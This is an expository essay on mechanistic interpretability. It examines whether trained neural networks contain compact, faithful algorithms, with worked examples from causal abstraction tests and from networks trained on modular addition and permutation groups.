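# Whether trained neural networks contain compact algorithms for interpretability to find

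## What mechanistic interpretability hopes to find

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by reverse-engineering its computation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers. No person picks these numbers; training adjusts them automatically over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Engineers can therefore build a system that translates text or plays a board game well even though nobody can state the method it uses. Researchers in the field want to recover that method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets an ambitious goal of completely specifying the network's computation, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode.

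Training does not guarantee that a network will contain a method short enough to be worth writing down. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Nanda (2024) said the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms a person can comprehend, though there is no incentive for those algorithms to be legible. He also granted that this claim is controversial outside the field.

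### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the units' values, called activations, change with the input.

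*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small network for a logical task with two inputs. On the input (0, 1), its two intermediate values are −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2. Outputs above zero count as "true", so the answer is "false". If an experimenter overwrites −0.34 with 1.34 and lets the rest of the computation run, the output becomes 0.48 and the answer changes to "true". Researchers can read every number in an artificial network exactly and change any of them at will, while neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain.

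Understanding a network's numbers takes more than reading them, and is usually compared to decompiling a program. Someone who has only the compiled binary, the machine instructions without the source code, can often work out what the program does. In Olah's June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the network's parameters (its weights) correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the program's memory. The reverse engineer has to work out which parts of memory hold a single variable and what each variable stands for, because an instruction such as "y = x + 5" is meaningless without knowing what x and y are.

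The comparison with decompiling is limited in an important way, because a neural network never had source code. A decompiler is used to recover something that a programmer wrote in readable form and a compiler turned into a binary. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, another talk, explains that training goes directly from an objective to the network. Whether a readable version could exist is therefore part of what researchers have to establish.

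Features play the role of variables. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its internal activity, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of units. A car detector in a vision model is a standard example. Olah finds this definition unsatisfactory because it excludes features that humans would not recognise, and he prefers to define features as whatever independent parts the network's representation decomposes into. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. Nanda's best guess is that networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has units, using directions that overlap only slightly.

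A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph (the diagram of which unit feeds which) that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. It corresponds to the code of a program whose variables are features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles, in which some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. They say an explanation needs both a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the mapping from each of its variables to a place in the network.

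Méloux and colleagues also state two assumptions on which the field rests. One is that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and the other is that a sparse subset of the network executes this algorithm. They cite some support, mostly from pruning studies, in which researchers delete a large share of a network's weights and find that it works almost as well as before. This is decent evidence for sparsity but much weaker evidence for simplicity, because a network of a billion weights that still works after losing nine tenths of them has a hundred million left, and pruning does not make those any easier to understand.

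### Four demands on an explanation

In one sense, a trained network always contains an algorithm. Running it on an input (the forward pass) is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, which anyone with the weights can write down. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that such a description of a language model could be mathematically complete yet useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a given context. Researchers therefore have to hope for more than an algorithm, and it helps to separate four demands that people often conflate.

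An explanation is compact if it is much shorter than the list of the network's weights. It is faithful if it matches what happens inside the network as well as the network's outputs. It is unique if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests, and findable if people can locate it with a feasible amount of work.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that receives three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. The list of the network's weights is a perfectly faithful description but not at all compact. A table of all 1,000 possible inputs with their sums gets every output right but contains no steps to compare with the network's internals. "Add x and y, then add z" fits on one line and also gets every output right. So does "add y and z, then add x", and the outputs alone cannot distinguish the two.

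In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction in general terms. They call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness, and they consider the latter the goal of the field. Here, "faithful" has that stricter meaning.

### Testing faithfulness by intervention

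To find out which order of addition the network uses, a researcher has to change something inside it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues base their test on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state and changing the corresponding variable have matching effects.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), its intermediate sum is 9. If that 9 replaces the intermediate sum on (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, called an interchange intervention, by recording the activations at L on (4, 5, 6) and writing them over the activations at L while the network runs on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right,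 the network also outputs 12. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their outputs match for every pair of inputs, both for interventions at L and for interventions at the location that holds z. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the outputs match. Researchers usually estimate it from a random sample of pairs, since testing every pair is rarely practical.

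A network built by hand shows how the test catches a description that predicts every output correctly. Its three hidden units compute x + y, y + z and x + z, and its output is half their total. On (1, 2, 3) the units hold 3, 5 and 4, and the output is correctly 6. Replacing the first unit's 3 with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), changes the output to 9, but the algorithm "add x and y, then add z" gives 12. That description is compact and correct on all 1,000 inputs, but it is unfaithful as an account of what the unit contributes. Probing, an older technique, would have missed this. A probe is a small model trained to read a property off the activations, and it would have read x + y off that unit without error. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that a probe can succeed on information that plays no causal role.

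There is a complication, and the same little network displays it. Suppose the experimenter may intervene on weighted mixtures of units as well as on single ones. Adding the units for y + z and x + z, subtracting the unit for x + y and halving the result always gives z. So one can raise x + y to 9 while holding that mixture at 3 and keeping the difference between the other two units as it was. The three units then have to hold 9, 8 and 7, and the output is 12, exactly as the algorithm predicts. The hypothesis now passes. By symmetry, so do "add y and z, then add x" and "add x and z, then add y". Three incompatible algorithms satisfy one test on one network. (Méloux and colleagues found the same trouble, on a larger scale, in small trained networks.)

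It therefore matters how much freedom the mapping is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the mapping, any network can be matched to any algorithm that computes the same outputs, under fairly weak conditions (chiefly that the hidden layers keep distinct inputs distinct). Using flexible non-linear mappings, they also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, for the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Those models cannot do the task, so that accuracy presumably came from the mapping. As training progressed, however, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score, so training does put something into the network that the test can detect.

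Most researchers allow only linear mappings, meaning weighted mixtures of the kind above. This choice is based more on experience than on proof. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations.

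Within such limits, the test can distinguish between networks. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of quantifiers and negations. The network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time and partly realised the tree-structured logic that had generated the correct answers, though the match was only approximate. A simpler recurrent network was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

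### Why a compact description may not exist

The natural measure of compactness is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. The choice of language matters less than one might expect, because every language has only a limited number of short descriptions.

A function that takes ten bits and returns yes or no has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. It can be written as a list of 1,024 answers, so there are 2^1024 such functions. If each description is a string of bits, there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^999 = 2^1000 − 1 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, and each describes at most one function. Fewer than one function in 2^24, or about one in 17 million, therefore has a description shorter than 1,000 bits. For the rest, even the shortest description saves at most 24 bits over listing the answers. A different description language can change which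 functions have short descriptions, but it can't raise this limit.

Tolerating mistakes helps less than it seems. If a description only has to be right on about 90% of inputs, meaning at most 102 errors in 1,024, it covers every function that differs from it on at most 102 inputs. There are fewer than 2^480 such functions for each description, so all the descriptions shorter than 500 bits could together cover fewer than 2^980 functions, which is still less than one in 2^44 of all possible functions.

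For a network with only ten input bits, the full table of inputs and outputs may well be shorter than the weights, and so might pass for a compact description. With a hundred input bits, the table has about 10^30 rows. Olah sees this as the reason to read the parameters, which are a finite description of the network's behaviour over a space of inputs too large for anyone to survey. But of all lists of weights with a given number of bits, fewer than one in 2^24 can be shortened by more than 24 bits. An explanation much shorter than the weights therefore exists only if many different lists compute the same function, or if training produced a list that is far from typical.

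There are good reasons to think it is far from typical. Trained networks are not random functions, and the tasks people train them on are not random either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility. The positions of an idealised pendulum over time fill a long table, yet an equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of them. Training data drawn from the world inherit regularities of this sort, and a network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have picked some of them up. A network trained on randomised data may memorise its examples, but it has nothing to generalise from. The hope for compact algorithms thus rests on the task and on training, and it should be stronger for some tasks than for others. (Some theorists claim in addition that training itself favours simple programs.)

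Even a short description of a network may not be one that a person can use. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original file but doesn't help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which in its weak form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They regard the conjecture as necessary for the field's success, but say they offer no argument that it is true.

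The length of an explanation also depends on how much of the behaviour it has to cover. Nanda expects that people will be able to reason in broad terms about what large models do, but that the models will also contain an enormous number of heuristics that merely correlate with the right answer. An explanation of 99.9% of a model's performance would have to include those heuristics too. Olah warned against expecting a short explanation. He thinks the work should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated computer program. The result could still be far shorter than a list of hundreds of billions of parameters, but too long for one person to hold in mind.

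### Existence and findability

A compact and faithful explanation could exist without researchers being able to find it. A network with only 100 connections has 2^100 subsets of connections, each a candidate circuit, and nobody can enumerate them all for networks of realistic size. Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to search without enumerating every circuit. Some researchers start with "where". They score individual components by their effect on the output, keep the important ones, and then try to interpret them. Others start with "what", a candidate algorithm, and search the network for places that might represent its variables. That search can be automated, but there is no systematic method for choosing the candidates, so this approach will not find an algorithm that no one has thought of. Even in principle, no procedure can compute the length of the shortest description for every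 object in a language as expressive as an ordinary programming language, so a researcher who has a long explanation generally cannot prove that there isn't a much shorter one.

Failed attempts to explain a network are hard to interpret. When a questioner asked Nanda whether he had ever tried to falsify the hypothesis that networks are understandable, he replied that it is very hard to tell an uninterpretable network from a "skill issue" on the researcher's part. He had given up on explaining how models recall facts because the individual neurons made no sense, but he thought newer tools for separating overlapping features might reopen the question. Shared standards do not yet settle such cases either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, with core assumptions that often remain implicit. The ambiguity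 shrinks only when a network is small enough for researchers to check every candidate, or when the task has a known mathematical structure that suggests which algorithm to look for.

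## Modular addition and other group operations

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and any sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0. The task is close to ideal for reverse engineering because mathematicians understand it completely and researchers can check a proposed explanation on all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. It also gave the field its best-known success. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on 30% of the inputs and worked out from its weights how it adds.

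The network is a transformer (the architecture behind large language models) with one layer. It looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the two inputs a and b. Attention, which mixes information from different positions in the input, combines the two embeddings, and a hidden layer of 512 units processes the result. Each unit applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and the candidate with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has roughly 227,000 weights, far more than the number of entries in a full table of correct answers.

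### Addition by rotation

The recovered algorithm treats numbers as angles. Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 sit at equal distances around a circle, so that a has the angle wa, where w = 2π/113. Adding b means turning by a further wb. A sum of 113 makes one full turn and ends at 0, so the wrap-around needs no step of its own. The same works for w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k can be any whole number from 1 to 56. Consecutive numbers then lie k places apart on the circle. For each frequency that the network uses, there are three steps:

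1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

Step 3 is easy for a network because the weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) as constants. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which happens only when c is the right answer. The network then adds the scores from its different frequencies.

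Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 as an example, with k = 1. One place on the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 3 has the coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 has (−0.223, −0.975). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62 and a sine of (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78. These are the coordinates of the number 1, and 8 is indeed 1 modulo 7. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows, first with one frequency and then with two and three:

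| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 1, 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| k = 1, 2, 3 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the answer right, by a margin of 0.38 over the nearest rivals. One is still enough in principle at modulus 113, but the margin shrinks to 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Networks turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. The network would therefore have to multiply its scores by about 1,500 to make the right answer even ten times as probable as its closest rival. That requires large weights and also magnifies any noise.

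Using several frequencies solves this problem because each one arranges the numbers differently around the circle. With k = 14, the wrong answers closest to c are c + 8 and c − 8, while with k = 42 they are c + 35 and c − 35. A wrong answer can be close to the right one on some circles, but it is unlikely to be close on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer (16 places away) scores about 2.6, a margin of 2.4.

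### Tests on the trained network

Several kinds of evidence tie this algorithm to the network's weights. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, shows that only six of the 56 possible frequencies have a significant presence in the embedding, whereas random weights would spread over all 56. Later parts of the network use five of the six. The map from the hidden units to the scores is made almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the map's size. Along those ten directions, the hidden layer's values closely match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as step 2 requires, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores.

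Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, since observations alone can mislead. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply raised the loss (the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers), while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Restricting the hidden layer's output to the ten directions halved the loss, and keeping only what lay outside those directions made the network worse than uniform guessing. They then replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.

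This is strong evidence that the network relies on these waves and little else, but the account is not quite complete. The cleaned-up network performs better than the real one, so the real one must contain other components that slightly worsen its performance, and nobody has described them. The other 79 hidden units fit the formulas less well. Most importantly, the tests show that the hidden layer contains the products in step 2, but not how it computes them. A ReLU layer adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, and it isn't obvious how that could multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb).

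### Grokking

Early in training, before it learned this algorithm, the network answered all of its training examples correctly but failed on most other pairs. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported such sudden late generalisation in 2022, called it grokking.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could track its formation by computing two quantities throughout training. The restricted loss measures how well the network would do if only the five final frequencies counted, and the excluded loss measures how well it would do on its training examples without them. For the first 1,400 epochs the five frequencies play no role, so the network is memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, because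 the network is gradually coming to rely on the wave algorithm, although performance on both training and unseen examples looks flat. Only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 does the network shed what it had memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps during this last phase, after the algorithm has been forming for thousands of epochs.

Weight decay, a term in training that steadily shrinks all weights, seems to drive the shift from memorisation to rotation, because rotation solves the whole task with smaller weights than a memorised list of some 3,800 answers. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks never generalised. With enough training data, the delay before generalisation disappeared.

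This bears on why a trained network would contain a compact algorithm at all. Training reached a very atypical set of weights here because it favored small weights, rather than short descriptions. Small weights and a short description went together on this task, but they may not on others.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether other networks trained on modular addition learn the same algorithm. Using modulus 59, they compared a standard transformer like the network above with one whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both designs learned to place the numbers on circles. Circular embeddings seem to be general in networks trained on this task, as *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found them. The two designs appeared to differ in what they do after the embedding.

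The clock procedure is the one already described, which adds angles and therefore needs multiplication. Attention can supply it, because attention multiplies one quantity that depends on the input by another. With fixed attention that route is closed. The network with fixed attention instead takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. By the usual formulas for sums of cosines and sines, the midpoint of a and b is

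cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The first factor may move the midpoint closer to the centre or flip it to the opposite side, but the midpoint stays on the line through the centre at the angle w(a+b)/2. All pairs with the same sum therefore share a line, and different sums have different lines. The lines divide the disc like cuts through a pizza, which gave the procedure its name. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 205.7 degrees, at a distance of 0.62 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 1.

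The remaining task is to double the angle, and ReLU units can do this. A hidden unit measures how far the midpoint lies in some direction and drops negative values. Two units that measure in opposite directions together give the absolute value, which is the same at both ends of a line and so repeats twice in every turn. A quantity that repeats twice per turn of the midpoint is a wave in w(a+b) itself. If many units measure in directions spread around the circle, suitable output weights make everything except this wave cancel, and the score for c comes out proportional to

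|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is one way a layer that cannot multiply can produce the products of step 2, but it introduces the extra factor at the front. When a and b lie opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre and the score is zero for every c. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite.

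This weakness makes the pizza procedure easy to recognise. In Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network, the score of the right answer depends strongly on a − b, but in the standard transformer it does not. They measured this with a ratio that is near 0 if a − b determines the score and near 1 if it is irrelevant. The ratio was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza formula predicts identical responses, unlike the clock formula. The similarity was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the standard one. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

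The reduced networks also show why additional circles help. With a single circle, the fixed-attention network gets 33% of answers right and fails completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it gets 91% right. Pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the next, so running the same flawed procedure on several circles compensates for the errors on each. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two procedures as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Some networks used neither procedure and did not place the numbers on circles at all. If small design changes can alter the algorithm a tiny network learns, it is harder to learn about large networks by studying small ones.

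### One algorithm or several

Two later papers argue that the difference is mostly superficial. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. It implies that a number's remainders when divided by 7 and 13 determine its remainder when divided by 91, and the same holds for any factors with no common divisor greater than 1. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

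Waves can carry out this procedure. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a unit that responds only to its crests tests the remainder on division by 6. Since 113 is prime, no wave repeats exactly within it, but the crest of a wave still picks out a group of numbers. For frequency 14, the group is c, c ± 8, c ± 16 and a few more. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. On their account, every network uses a handful of frequencies, each of which narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and outputs the number where these cosets overlap. The clock and the pizza would be two implementations of this procedure.

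McCracken and colleagues support the account with a theorem and experiments on many trained networks. The theorem shows that if a network draws its frequencies at random, a number that grows only logarithmically with the modulus is enough for a comfortable margin. For modulus 113, it implies that five random frequencies give a margin above 0.5 at least 87% of the time. In experiments with moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. In both transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers, the input to almost every first-layer unit was the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, both of the same frequency. Replacing the units with such formulas did not reduce accuracy in most training settings. This finding is compatible with the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues had fitted, because they looked at the units after the ReLU,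 while McCracken and colleagues looked before it. For modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks used them more often than expected by chance.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues published as typical examples of the clock and the pizza, and analysed all hidden units of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the units' inputs, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave almost identical statistics for the two designs. Only a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, looked different. Its points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which can be flattened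 into the disc.

This may not settle the matter. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the shape of the activity entering the hidden layer, while the contrast between 0.17 and 0.85 concerns the output scores. Two networks may have the same shape of activity at that layer and still differ in their output scores. The evidence is also mostly descriptive, whereas the stricter notion of faithfulness requires interventions. Still, it makes the original clock explanation harder to defend for the standard transformer, since adding two points is not the same as adding their angles.

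Whether two networks count as running different algorithms depends partly on the level of detail we choose for describing them. At the coarsest level, every accurate network computes a + b modulo n. At a somewhat finer level, networks add up a few waves that all peak at the right answer. A still finer description includes how strongly the scores depend on a − b. At the finest level, every training run has its own frequencies and small errors, so no two networks share an explanation. Coarse descriptions hold for more networks but predict less about each one. A researcher can use the pizza formula, but not the approximate Chinese Remainder account, to predict which inputs will go wrong when a circle is missing. Under causal abstraction, one coarse algorithm can be a faithful abstraction of two finer ones that are incompatible with each other, so a claim that an explanation is unique has to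 specify a level of detail.

The approximate Chinese Remainder account is coarse, so it also risks fitting everything. The best candidates for accurate networks that might count against it have one hidden layer and no trained embedding, and they use every available frequency instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either an embedding or another layer reduces the number of frequencies, and they say they don't know why.

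Multiplication modulo 113 provides a warning of a different kind. Networks learn it as well as they learn addition, but earlier studies found that they use all frequencies at once, and it looked as if the algorithm might simply be messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, traces the mess to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3, and one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 3 is the first power and 5 is the fifth, so 3 × 5 is the sixth, which is 1. If one sorts the numbers by exponent before taking the Fourier transform, a few frequencies suffice again and the units fall into neat groups. The network adds on a circle just as before, with the numbers in another order. Anyone who had stopped after the first analysis would have concluded that there was no compact algorithm to find. (Large language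 models seem to add with the help of similar waves, though they have to share the space with much else.)

### Composing permutations

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element must leave any element it is combined with unchanged, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and the bracketing of a longer combination must not affect the result. A richer example is S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation is to carry out one rearrangement after another. Unlike in addition, the order matters. A network can learn this operation from examples, and it groks in the same way as it does on modular addition.

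*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations. For S5, the group of permutations of five objects, they can be five-by-five matrices of zeros and ones that shuffle five coordinates. The trace of such a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the number of objects that stay in place. To combine a and b, the network would look up their matrices and multiply them. For each candidate c, it would then multiply by the matrix that undoes c and take the trace. The trace is 5 if c is correct, because every object is back in its place, and at most 3 otherwise, because at least two objects are out of place. With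 rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm for modular addition is a special case.

In one network trained on S5, the scores were close to a combination of two such traces. One comes from the shuffling matrices, after removing a direction that no shuffle affects, and the other from a representation that records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Together they explained 85% of the variance in the scores, and the loss did not change when Chughtai and colleagues removed the rest. The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only the 17 that these two representations need. The researchers also reported that they could extract the product matrix from the hidden layer. All the networks they trained used representations, but which ones, and how many, varied from one training run to the next.

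Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture but reached a different conclusion. They found units that test for membership in cosets, which for a group like S5 can be sets such as "all rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5". They found no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, apart from the trivial case of odd and even permutations.

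Such a test needs no multiplication. Suppose the right-hand rearrangement acts first and sends 1 to some place m. The combination sends 1 to 5 exactly if the left-hand one then sends m to 5. So a unit assigns a number to each of the five places, for instance 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the number of the place that the left-hand rearrangement sends to 5 and subtracts the number of the place to which the right-hand one sends 1. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and the unit outputs zero. If they differ, the sum is positive or negative. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second unit with reversed signs is needed to detect those cases. When either unit is active, the combination does not send 1 to 5, and the output weights favour the candidates that don't. There are 25 such tests, one for each object and place, and together their results identify the rearrangement.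 In effect, each candidate's score reflects how many cosets it shares with the right answer.

The two algorithms give the same scores for these cosets, though they sound very different. The number of cosets that c shares with the right answer is the number of objects that both send to the same place. This is also the number of objects that stay put after applying the right answer and then undoing c, which is the trace. Evidence about the scores therefore cannot decide between the two accounts, and the 85% that Chughtai and colleagues found supports both.

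Stander and colleagues therefore examined the networks' internals. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and for each unit they searched all the group's subgroups (156 for S5 and 1,455 for S6) for the one whose cosets fit best. Most units were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup, and removing the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, because the contributions no longer cancelled, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single unit respond to both positive and negative cases, lowered the loss. An account based on matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this improvement.

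They found it sobering that two careful teams disagreed about what the network does, even though it was tiny, its task was fully understood, and the researchers had every possible input.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both teams had seen part of the same structure. The easiest case to picture is the group of rearrangements of four objects. If the objects are the corners of a tetrahedron, every rearrangement is a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto each other. Wu and colleagues found such tetrahedra in the weights of networks trained on this group. For five objects, the corresponding solid has five corners in four dimensions.

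In this picture, the numbers that a unit assigns to the places are the positions of the corners along one fixed direction, like the heights of the corners of a tetrahedron held at an angle. The unit compares two heights, which cancel when the combination sends one given corner to another. Units are constant on cosets because all rearrangements that send a corner to the same place give it the same height. They look like pieces of matrices because heights after a rotation are linear in the entries of the rotation matrix. A complete circuit has units for all 25 ordered pairs of corners, and all of them use the same direction. This shared direction, which neither of the earlier accounts included, matters most because it makes the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so a circuit that is right about one input is right about all of them.

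The picture explains why networks learn one representation of S5 much more often than another of the same dimension, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. The one networks learn more often needs a solid with only 5 corners and thus 25 units, while the other needs 10 corners and 100 units.

### Explanations as proofs

Both earlier accounts had passed tests, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter one. They used the approach Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. The longest such proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This always gives the exact accuracy, but nobody could do it for a network with a realistic number of inputs. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network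 works in place of some of the checking. Without that knowledge, a short proof can show only that accuracy is at least zero.

To prove a bound on a group network's accuracy, we first build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and compute the margin by which the right answer wins on each input. We then find an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Finally, we count the inputs whose margin exceeds this limit, since the real network must be right on those. The procedure has to be sound, meaning that it never overstates the accuracy, even when the explanation is false. A wrong explanation gives an idealised network that is far from the real one, which makes the bound weaker but still valid.

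The length of the proof, or the time it takes to check, measures how much the explanation compresses the network, and the tightness of the bound measures how much of the network the explanation captures. These correspond fairly well to compactness and faithfulness. Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained from 151 random starting points to pick the largest of several numbers, using 102 ways of constructing the proof. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations tended to give tighter bounds.

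Wu and colleagues applied it to 100 networks trained on S5, all of them practically perfect. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while a proof based on the solids took 0.75 seconds because the idealised network is symmetric and can be checked on a single input. The modest difference in time would grow with the size of the group. The proof guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for roughly half of the networks, with 45 of them at 95% or more, and guaranteed nothing for most of the rest. The average bound was 50.4%. A proof based only on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network.

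Wu and colleagues looked into the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction along which units measure heights differed between pairs of corners. These networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, as if training had got stuck. In others, some of the pairs were missing. For the 55 networks without either defect, the average bound was 91.7%. All 100 networks, including those for which the proofs failed, had the properties that the earlier accounts described, so attempting the proofs revealed a gap in understanding that the other tests had not. Wu and colleagues also repeated some of Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account to be wrong, and the results were qualitatively the same as before. Passing those interventions is evidently weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them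 would be strong evidence against it.

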